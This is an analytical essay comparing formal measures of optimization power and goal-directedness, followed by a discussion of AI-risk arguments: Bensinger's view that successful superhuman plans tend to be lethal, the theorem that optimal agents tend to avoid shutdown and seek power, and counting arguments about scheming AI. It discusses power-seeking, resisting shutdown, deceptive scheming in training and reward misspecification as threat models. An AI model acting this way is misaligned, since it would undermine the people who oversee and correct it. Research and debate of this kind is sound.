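Alex Altair keeps Yudkowsky's number but no longer uses it as the definition. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, optimization happens when the state of a system moves up an ordering, which need not be anyone's preferences. The bits measure how far up it has got. The "absolute optimization" of a state $x$ is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{a state ranked at least as high as } x).$$

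Altair imagines space probes landing on a foggy planet and rolling to the bottom of craters that nobody can see from above. This surprises observers who expected flat ground, but not those with a map of the craters. For a rocket programmed to bring samples home, he lists several baselines, including every position in space and every orbit that uses the same energy. Each baseline gives a different number, and Altair accepts that the choice depends on what we want to measure against.

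In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant objected that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Another replied that the baseline doesn't have to match what we believe. We ask how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, and knowing that one is present doesn't change the answer. This meets the objection, but it is hard to suppose the optimizer absent. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) quotes the essay *Meaning and Agency* on this difficulty. The essay uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive but not which turns the friend will take. To get a baseline of random turns, he has to forget that the driver wants to reach the airport while keeping everything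 else he knows, which he can only do if he has already identified the driver as an agent. The measure can therefore only test something already suspected of being an optimizer.

The number of bits also depends on how we group outcomes. Altair's example is three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads. Four of the eight equally likely sequences have at least two heads, so heads-heads-tails is worth 1 bit. If we also slightly prefer heads that come early, only three heads in a row beats heads-heads-tails, so the same flips are worth 2 bits.

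The figure changes again if we treat the four possible numbers of heads as equally likely. Three heads are then worth 2 bits instead of 3. Counting descriptions equally allows almost any answer. With one kind of success and one kind of failure, success is worth 1 bit. It is worth 10 bits if we list 1,023 ways to fail, and about 0.001 bits if we instead list 1,023 ways to succeed and only one way to fail. Using probabilities removes this problem, because failure doesn't become more likely when we describe it in more detail, but it doesn't remove the effect of breaking ties.

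Flint's definition also needs some way of grouping states, since it requires the target set to be small relative to the basin, and their relative size depends on how we count. The inner half of a round dartboard, measured from the centre to the edge, is half the board if we count distances from the centre equally and a quarter if we count areas equally. For a house or a tree, the target is tiny on any sensible count, so the choice hardly matters.

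### Adding how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for one that also uses a utility function $u$. In their setup, $p$ gives the probabilities of outcomes by default and $p_a$ gives them when the agent takes action $a$. They write $E_p(u)$ for average utility under $p$. Their version of Yudkowsky's measure averages the score over the outcomes that the agent might get:

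$$\text{OP}_{EY} = -\sum_x p_a(x)\,\log_2 \sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y).$$

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they tried weighting each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, $w$:

$$\text{OP}_{UY} = -\sum_x p_a(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}{\sum_y p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}.$$

They adapted a third formula from a proposal that Altair made in 2012, which was to divide the rate at which expected utility changes by its current size:

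$$\text{OP}_{AA} = \frac{E_{p_a}(u)-E_p(u)}{|E_p(u)|}.$$

Scott Garrabrant suggested the fourth. It asks how far the default probabilities would have to move to do at least as well as the agent. The distance is the KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when two distributions are the same. For an agent that improves on the default, the score is the smallest such distance:

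$$\text{OP}_{SG} = \min_{q:\;E_q(u)\ge E_{p_a}(u)} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

If the agent makes things worse, the score is minus the smallest $D_{KL}(p_a\,\|\,q)$ over distributions $q$ that do at least as well as the default.

These formulas can give different answers about which of two agents is the better optimizer. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. A cautious agent always gets 3, while a gambler gets 0 or 4 with equal probability.

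| | Cautious agent | Gambler | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Weighted by utility | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Altair's ratio | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's score | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0 |

The averaged version of Yudkowsky's score ranks both the gambler and doing nothing above the cautious agent, even though only the cautious agent improves on the default. Yudkowsky's own method avoids this because it ranks plans by expected utility.

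The weighted formula has another fault, which is that adding an outcome with no chance of happening changes the score. Both posts raise this objection, but they say that a terrible impossible outcome can push the score as low as we like. If we add one with a utility of −1,000, the scores instead rise to 0.58 and 0.79, almost exactly Yudkowsky's. This happens because 0, 3 and 4 are nearly equal when measured from −1,000, so the weights stop mattering.

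### Seven conditions that don't fit together

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote down what they wanted from a measure:

1. It is continuous in $p$, $p_a$ and $u$.
2. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to $u$ leaves it unchanged.
4. It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
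6. The score of a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each action (they call this convex-linearity).
7. It is interesting and not weird.

They prove that a measure meets the first six conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\text{OP}(p,p_a,u)=E_{p_a}(v),$$

where $v$ is the same utility function rescaled and shifted so that $E_p(v)=0$, and depends continuously on $p$ and on $u$ (ignoring differences of scale and zero point). The proof is fairly short. Condition 6 makes the score an average of values attached to single outcomes. By condition 5, those values must rank all gambles as expected utility does, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that only a rescaled and shifted copy of $u$ can do that. Condition 4 fixes the zero point.

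So the first six conditions just give back expected utility in different units. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The result conflicts with condition 7 only if we find all such measures uninteresting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call it "moderately strong evidence" and leave open that a cleverer choice of scale might be useful. (The theorem also has to exclude utility functions that rate every outcome the same. Shrinking $u$ towards zero never changes a scale-free score, so the score can't fall continuously to the zero that condition 4 then requires.)

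Yudkowsky's averaged score and the weighted version fail conditions 1, 4 and 5. Altair's ratio fails condition 3 and is undefined when the default expected utility is zero. Garrabrant's score fails condition 6 but, according to the post, meets the first five. It seems to me the most promising of the four on these criteria. Oddly, though, an agent that always gets the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, because no finite change in the logarithms of the default probabilities makes the other outcomes impossible.

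A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned conditions 4 and 5, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimization power than doing a menial job if the job pays more. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. I think the commenter has identified the source of the trouble. Improbability measures how hard a result is to get by accident, expected utility measures how much someone wants it, and nobody has shown that a single number should measure both.

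### Optimization as a shorter description

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility with bits in a different way. A good code gives short descriptions to likely states and long ones to unlikely states. If a model $M$ gives state $x$ probability $M(x)$, the best code for that model uses $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits to describe $x$. Wentworth chooses a model that gives higher probability to states the agent prefers. For a house-builder, the model gives a finished house a higher probability than a pile of timber, so the house has a shorter description.

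For any utility function over finitely many states, we can build such a model by setting

$$M(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}.$$

The description length is then a constant minus $u(x)$, so shortening the average description is the same as raising expected utility. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the descriptions take about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The average is 1.64 bits for the cautious agent and 2.64 for the gambler. The gambler's average is 1 bit longer because its expected utility is 1 lower.

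The average length is also the sum of the entropy of the outcomes (how unpredictable they are) and the KL divergence of their actual distribution from the model. The divergence is 1.64 bits for both agents, and the gambler's coin flip adds 1 bit of entropy. An optimizer in this sense makes the world more predictable, brings it closer to a particular model, or both.

This is a helpful way to think about goals, but it doesn't give a scale for optimization power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that doubling every utility doubles the number of bits saved without changing the agent's choices. These bits are units of utility and don't measure how unlikely the result was.

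### How well a goal predicts what an agent does

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a prediction that assumes an agent has a particular goal with one that treats every available action as equally likely.

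To get a prediction from a goal, they take each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the agent best. For a policy $\pi$ and utility function $u$,

$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;E_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log \pi'(D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right],$$

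where $\pi'$ ranges over those most-random policies, $D$ over the agent's decisions, and $n_D$ is the number of options at each. The probability $\pi'(D)$ takes into account what the agent observes before it decides.

In their example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes the right way 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model assigns that the same probability. With natural logarithms, the model's average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

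In the ten-fork maze with one way out, MEG agrees with Yudkowsky's measure for a walker who always escapes but differs considerably from it for one who escapes half the time.

| Bits in the ten-fork maze | Escapes half the time | Always escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over random action | 9 | 10 |
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged | 5 | 10 |
| MEG | 4 | 10 |
| Garrabrant's score | 0.99 | infinite |

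MEG gives 4 bits because its best model puts half its probability on the escape route and spreads the other half over 1,023 dead ends. The model does 9 bits better than chance when the walker escapes and about 1 bit worse when it fails, which averages to 4.

Measuring predictions instead of results therefore still relies on improbability. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that actions provide for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This is closer to the Bayesian comparison that Yudkowsky's commenter wanted than a count of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved would be. It also means that consistent failure can score highly. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores a full bit, because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as always running towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative sign,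 but they leave this out for simplicity.

MEG gives the bottle cap a score of zero if we treat it as having only one option. The liver is a harder case, because the hypothesis that it maximizes its owner's income seems to predict its behaviour well when we compare that behaviour with random chemical activity, almost all of which would kill the owner. We would have to compare that goal with others, such as keeping the body healthy, and have some reason to prefer them.

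The choice of goals matters even more when nobody knows what the agent wants. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a whole class of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. If the class contains a goal for every dead end in the maze, a walker that always takes the same route scores 10 bits wherever the route ends. Under Yudkowsky's message-length argument, the bits needed to name the dead end would count against that score. Orseau and colleagues (2018) similarly use a prior over utility functions in an earlier method, which MacDermott and colleagues call the closest to theirs.

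### Criticism and successors since 2025

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of this kind is possible. Some of their examples are weak. In one, they imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where all behaviour is equally good for getting cheese, and say that any agent is then goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every behaviour in that grid a score of zero, which is sensible.

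Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the detail of goals is better. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. Goals like these often predict the same behaviour, so a score can't separate them until somebody puts the agent in a situation where the predictions differ. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that have to anticipate each other's moves. Calculating the best strategies in such cases can take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since on Dennett's view attributing a goal is justified by its usefulness for prediction.

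*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, separates willingness from ability. The method measures the skills that a task needs, such as estimating the height of a block when the task is to build a tower, and works out how well the model could do if it used those skills fully. A model scores 1 if it does that well and 0 if it does no better than random action. A model with poor skills can therefore score 1 on a task that it often fails. A score above 1 means that the testers misjudged the model's abilities. Improbability alone doesn't distinguish willingness from ability, because a capable agent that isn't trying and a weak agent that is trying hard can produce equally unlikely results.

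The agent's beliefs still matter. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* imagines Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. Everyone has told her that the button creates beautiful paintings, and all the evidence she has seen supports this, but it destroys them. If we look only at results, Alice seems to want paintings destroyed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by assessing an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. It also notes that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the agent, and the agent must act optimally in all of them.

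## The view that the danger lies in the successful plans themselves

An improbable result can be harmless, as the alphabetical bookshelf was. But Rob Bensinger (2023) uses a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* to argue that most plans that reach very hard goals are dangerous.

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in some existing formal language, counting thoughts and written output as actions. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the working of a human brain at high speed). He claims that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

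He gives three reasons. Inventing fast emulation usually takes so much knowledge and technology that whoever has it can do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats, because such steps help with almost any goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). Finally, people are both resources and threats, since an AI could use our bodies, food, water and air for something else, and we could build a rival AI with a different plan.

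Bensinger thinks the danger is "in the task itself". It doesn't require malice, self-awareness or anything mysterious about "agents". He allows that some successful plans are safe, but not many. He suggests that we find this hard to believe because nearly all the impressive plans we know of came from humans, who have similar values and limited abilities. One commenter objected that people have carried out many plans without killing everyone, and that the builders of the atomic bomb first checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. That is a good description of human science, but nobody has checked Bensinger's random plan in this way.

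If he is right that the danger lies in the actions, it doesn't help much to have an AI recommend plans instead of executing them. People who carry out a lethal plan they don't understand get the same result as a machine would. Bensinger contrasts this with the picture of AI as a lion that is harmless as long as it stays in its cage.

### Improbable success and harmful success

Suppose there are $2^{40}$ possible plans and 1,024 of them succeed. Success is then improbable by 30 bits. It is improbable by 30 bits if ten of the successful plans do harm, and by the same 30 bits if a thousand of them do. The probability of a harmful success is a product of two factors,

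$$P(\text{success and harm}) = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success}),$$

and optimization power measures only the first. Bensinger's conclusion is about the second, so all the support for it has to come from his three reasons and from the way he weights the plans.

The point about capabilities shows only that a successful plan could do harm. A laboratory that can emulate brains could presumably also make weapons, but it might not make them. The argument that successful plans are dangerous therefore depends more on the point about resources and threats, and it requires more than the fact that seizing resources helps.

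Suppose one plan in a thousand involves seizing resources by force. If seizing them makes a plan ten times as likely to succeed, only about 1 percent of the successful plans involve it. If it makes a plan a thousand times as likely to succeed, about half of them do. At a million times, the share is 99.9 percent. So for the vast majority of successful plans to be dangerous, dangerous steps must either be common among all plans or be almost necessary for success. Bensinger's reasons make this more plausible for brain emulation than for a Rubik's cube, where the only available actions are turns of the faces. He doesn't estimate any of these numbers.

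### What weighting by length does

Infinitely many plans can be written down, so they can't all be equally likely in a random draw. Bensinger gives no formula for weighting them. A common choice is to halve a plan's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, which strongly favours short plans.

This partly weakens his argument. If a harmless plan already succeeds, and adding a step that seizes a power station takes 50 more bits, the longer plan has less than a quadrillionth of the shorter one's weight. Under this weighting, a specific harmful step that the plan doesn't need will almost never come up.

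But adding restraints also makes a plan longer to describe. "Use all the copper within reach" is shorter than an instruction that also specifies whose copper it is and what to do if the owner refuses. No existing programming language has a short word for "without hurting anyone". If the shortest successful plans are short because they leave out such details, then giving shorter plans more weight increases the danger. Which effect is larger depends on the task and the language.

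A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* agreed that most of these plans would be disastrous, but thought the reason made the argument "mostly circular". The shortest way to write down a plan for brain emulation is probably something like "run this program on your cluster, then do what it says", where the program builds an extremely intelligent AI. The random plan would be dangerous because it contains a dangerous AI. Bensinger replied that this isn't circular and only adds a step to the explanation of how the plan kills people.

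He is right that the conclusion could still be true. But if the typical short plan works by building an AI, we need to know what that AI would want, and this is the question about agents that the thought experiment was supposed to avoid. (Whether real AI systems choose plans in anything like this way is a separate dispute. Bensinger thinks they resemble random plans more than they resemble the plans of a very clever human civilization, though he grants that neither is a particularly good approximation.)

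### Adding "and harms nobody"

The obvious remedy is to change the success condition so that a plan must achieve brain emulation and harm nobody. In the example with 1,024 successful plans, meeting the additional requirement takes a specific amount of extra optimization power.

| Harmful plans among the 1,024 successes | Chance that a success does harm | Bits to succeed | Bits to succeed and harm nobody |
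|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 30 | 30.01 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 30 | 35.4 |
| 1,023 | 99.9% | 30 | 40 |

If a share $h$ of the successful plans do harm, finding a harmless one takes $-\log_2(1-h)$ more bits of selection than finding any successful plan. Even if only one successful plan in a million is harmless, that is about 20 bits, which is small compared with the improbability of arriving at brain emulation by chance. So the rarity of safe plans can't be the whole problem. A process that is selective enough to find a successful plan needs to be only slightly more selective to find a harmless one, provided it can tell which plans are harmless. That condition is demanding, because bits don't measure how hard a search is.

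In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alexander Turner (2026) makes a similar point in reply to Bensinger. Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, imagines adding a correct safety constraint to a planner that otherwise maximizes its chance of success. The constrained planner never produces a dangerous plan, but it succeeds less often, and Turner calls this drop in success rate the alignment tax.

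The world determines how much chance of success an AI must give up to avoid harmful plans. For "torture everyone forever" no safe plan exists, so the danger lies in the task. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from how the AI selects its plans. Most tasks fall in between, and the outcome then depends on whether the AI will accept a lower chance of success to avoid harm. Turner counts that as a fact about "AI psychology", his term for anything that affects how the AI computes its next action. He compares it to standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. The doors make it impossible to get both fruits, but which one a person gets still depends on the person.

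Turner also thinks Bensinger uses the wrong name for his claim. Instrumental convergence, as Turner defines it, means that most goals give an AI a reason to take similar actions. Bensinger claims that most plans which achieve one hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Any statement about most plans needs a probability distribution over plans, and Turner argues that choosing a distribution means assuming something about how AIs select plans. For example, an AI that is averse to lying will choose different plans from an AI that hates people.

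A commenter gave a strong reply to Turner by comparing the problem to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. If there are many molecules, you will not manage to close the door with more than 55 percent of them on the left, because very few arrangements put that many there. The chance is about 14 percent with 100 molecules, but roughly one in $10^{23}$ with 10,000. A device that tracked every molecule and moved the door at the right moments could do it in principle, but nobody would therefore blame the failure on the door-closer's psychology. The commenter suggested that "most programs that produce brain emulation kill everyone" might similarly be a good first explanation of why a particular AI kills everyone, and that Turner needs to show more than that an AI could select differently.

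This is a fair criticism of Turner's argument, though the commenter leaves open whether the two cases are alike. One difference is that AI developers try to influence which plans their systems choose, sometimes by training directly against harmful ones, while the person closing the door does nothing to sort the molecules. The analogy holds to the extent that those efforts fail on tasks unlike anything in training. Turner suggests that a weaker claim might still hold, that optimizing hard for success tends to produce AIs that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

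Adding "and harms nobody" answers the thought experiment as Bensinger states it, since a plan drawn from the harmless successes is harmless by definition. But somebody still has to define harm in a way that covers what we care about, because a capable planner can do worse than random action if the definition leaves something out. Somebody also has to build an AI that applies the definition. Bensinger makes much the same point when he includes, in his list of what safety requires, machinery that samples from a much narrower space of plans and keeps doing so when the AI turns to new science.

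### What the theorem on power proves

Yudkowsky's airport example illustrates the principle that we can predict a capable agent's result but not its steps. *Instrumental convergence* treats convergence across goals as a qualification to this principle, because we may be able to predict some of the means an agent will use even without knowing its final goal or exact actions.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a claim of this kind. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, and when $\gamma = 1$ only the long-run average matters. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

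They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy collects from state $s$ under reward function $R$, then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where the average is over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

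In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or walk to a junction, from which it can enter room A or room B and stay there. Each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

Suppose that only the long-run average reward matters and that the off state and the two rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Staying on is best in four of the six possible assignments, and switching off is best in the other two. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on is best in 99 percent of the assignments.

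The general proof starts with any reward function that makes switching off the best choice. Exchanging the rewards of the off state and room A makes staying on the best choice instead. Different reward functions remain different after this exchange, so those that favour switching off can never be a majority.

Turner and colleagues prove this for any two actions where the futures available after one contain a copy of those available after the other. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. The agent must also be unable to reach the states involved except through these two actions. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. This holds for all discount rates, but few environments contain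 such exact copies. When $\gamma = 1$, the condition is much easier to meet, because only the states or loops where the agent can end up need to match.

Their example is Pac-Man, with the usual rules but any reward function in place of the score. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of loops open, so most reward functions favour staying alive. They conclude that agents which maximize average reward tend to avoid being switched off, and conjecture that optimal agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

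"Most" is weaker here than it sounds. The theorem guarantees only that the action with more options is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative, and the difference may be very small. An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's small environments, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

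In another example, an agent can go left, where half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another, or right, where there are three final states. Two of the three on the right are each reachable by just one action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find those two states, so in practice it has more options on the left. The theorem therefore describes agents that have already solved the search problem.

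### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks often hide part of the state from the agent and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality and shows that a wide range of decision procedures have similar tendencies if they are retargetable, roughly as Flint's thermostat is.

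That deals with imperfect agents, but the theorem still counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an AI with those rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't show this, though it may be true. To apply the result to trained systems, we need to know which goals training tends to produce, just as applying Bensinger's argument requires knowing which plans an AI tends to select.

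### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often conflate three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the further claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on the third claim, but the usual arguments support only the first.

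Agents have more than one goal, so they may not pursue something even if it would help with many of their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want total control over the world, and this isn't only because they would expect to fail.

A common response is that AIs will be misaligned, so they won't share these scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but it isn't a threat. The argument works only if an AI cares far too little about disempowering people, or wants something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh their disempowerment. He accepts that training goes wrong. One agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes put a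 bucket over its head, and another that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the required degree of misalignment.

Thorstad thinks that language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad gave this scenario to the language model GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognize the objection, but it is weak evidence for his view, because an AI can understand a value without acting on it, and answering a hypothetical question is very different from pursuing a goal with the means to achieve it.

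Thorstad's objections to the theorem are stronger. He says it addresses the wrong premise, because resistance to being switched off matters mainly once an AI is already trying to disempower people. But the theorem covers most rearrangements of any reward function, including ones with innocent aims, so it gives a reason to expect conflict with overseers even when the AI didn't set out to harm anyone. Thorstad does have a point that this leaves open how far the conflict would go. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

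Another objection is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of linked states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. In the example with two rooms, ten such states would make retiring to Dreamland the best choice in ten cases out of twelve, whereas switching off was best in one out of three. If we accept this result, we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if we reject it because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, we can't reliably infer from a count of states that agents avoid being switched off.

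Altair's coin flips raised the same difficulty about grouping outcomes. The best reply is probably to count only differences that goals could plausibly be about. An agent that wants paperclips or cures for cancer doesn't care which of ten ways it counts sheep, but it does care about many of the differences between states of the outside world. This reply preserves the intuition behind the theorem, but it assumes something about what AIs will want, and Thorstad concludes that the argument can't do without such assumptions.

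Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, the share of possible rearrangements of his values that put some crime first rises from half to three-quarters, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. The rearrangements would matter only if he could easily have ended up with those values, and he thinks he couldn't have, given how people learn morality.

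This is convincing for a person, because we know a good deal about how upbringing shapes people. But the two sides disagree about whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that it shouldn't disempower humanity. He gives no more argument for that than his opponents give for the view that it could easily learn something else.

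The case for risk also probably doesn't need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The version that Thorstad quotes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires only that "some" misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1 percent chance of doing so, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would. Thorstad could reply that the 1 percent figure needs justification, and that the other 99 systems might help stop the one that sought power.

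His objection has less force against Bensinger's version, which is about what else a plan does when it succeeds at a superhuman task, not about what agents will want. An AI with Thorstad's scruples would reject the harmful plans and keep looking, and it would sometimes have to give up. Turner's alignment tax is how often it would have to give up, and neither Bensinger nor his critics estimate this for a task like brain emulation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that preserving one's current goals doesn't belong on the list of supposedly convergent steps, since abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to it. Removing that step would do little damage to Bensinger's argument, which depends on gathering resources and removing threats.

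## The view that an AI's plans should be compared with learned behaviour, not random action

Critics of the random-plan picture think the right baseline for an AI's plans is the distribution it learns in training. Bensinger's thought experiment draws a plan from everything that anyone could write down, but nobody builds AI systems that way. A language model learns to predict human writing, further training adjusts what it has learned, and its plans come from the resulting distribution. The first plan it suggests can be one in a septillion among possible action sequences, and lethal plans can almost never come up even if they make up most of the successful sequences.

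Gyges gives the broadest version of this view in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Yudkowsky has answered creationists by pointing out that natural selection doesn't work by random assembly, and Gyges uses this answer against him. The protein that lets us see green is extremely unlikely to arise from scratch, but it is easy to reach by altering the protein for red, which is about 96 percent similar. AI developers likewise start from human data and existing systems and search from there. Gyges concedes that an AI trained on an objective with nothing human in it, such as pure mathematics, would learn few human-friendly values. The concession matters because developers also train AI systems by rewarding results, which can favour a plan that no person would have written.

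### A counting argument with a false conclusion

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this view. It disputes an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith had argued that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are in that sense "more" schemers that training could produce, so other things equal we should expect it to produce one.

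Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a neural network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about $10^{430,100,828}$ ways to assign an answer to every pair. Picking out the correct assignment takes 1.43 billion bits. In the experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 examples, which supply about 14,000 of those bits. The network generalizes to new sums, even though the logic of counting implies that it should fail, because nearly every assignment that fits the examples is wrong almost everywhere else.

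Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. They did this by rewarding the networks for bad answers on data held back from training. Some of these networks lie very close to the one that ordinary training finds, which in one case gets 98.5 percent of new examples right. Training therefore has a strong bias that a count of the possible networks leaves out.

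Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. There is no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

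Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody alone can't support a figure that low, because defeating an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. They do offer separate evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But they list these points very briefly and leave the details for later.

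### Counting with weights

Several people replied that we shouldn't count all functions equally. A simple function corresponds to more settings of a network's parameters than a complicated one does. If we count settings instead of functions, a network that has learned to add is no longer improbable, and we should expect networks to generalize. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* described counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. It takes fewer bits to specify "some goal or other" than to specify "helpfulness", because the first description leaves the remaining bits free to take any value.

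Another participant asked what counting possibilities still contributes once the weights are in place. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but 0.6 is still an excellent estimate. The point seems right, since we learn very little from the number of bad possibilities unless we also know how training distributes probability over them.

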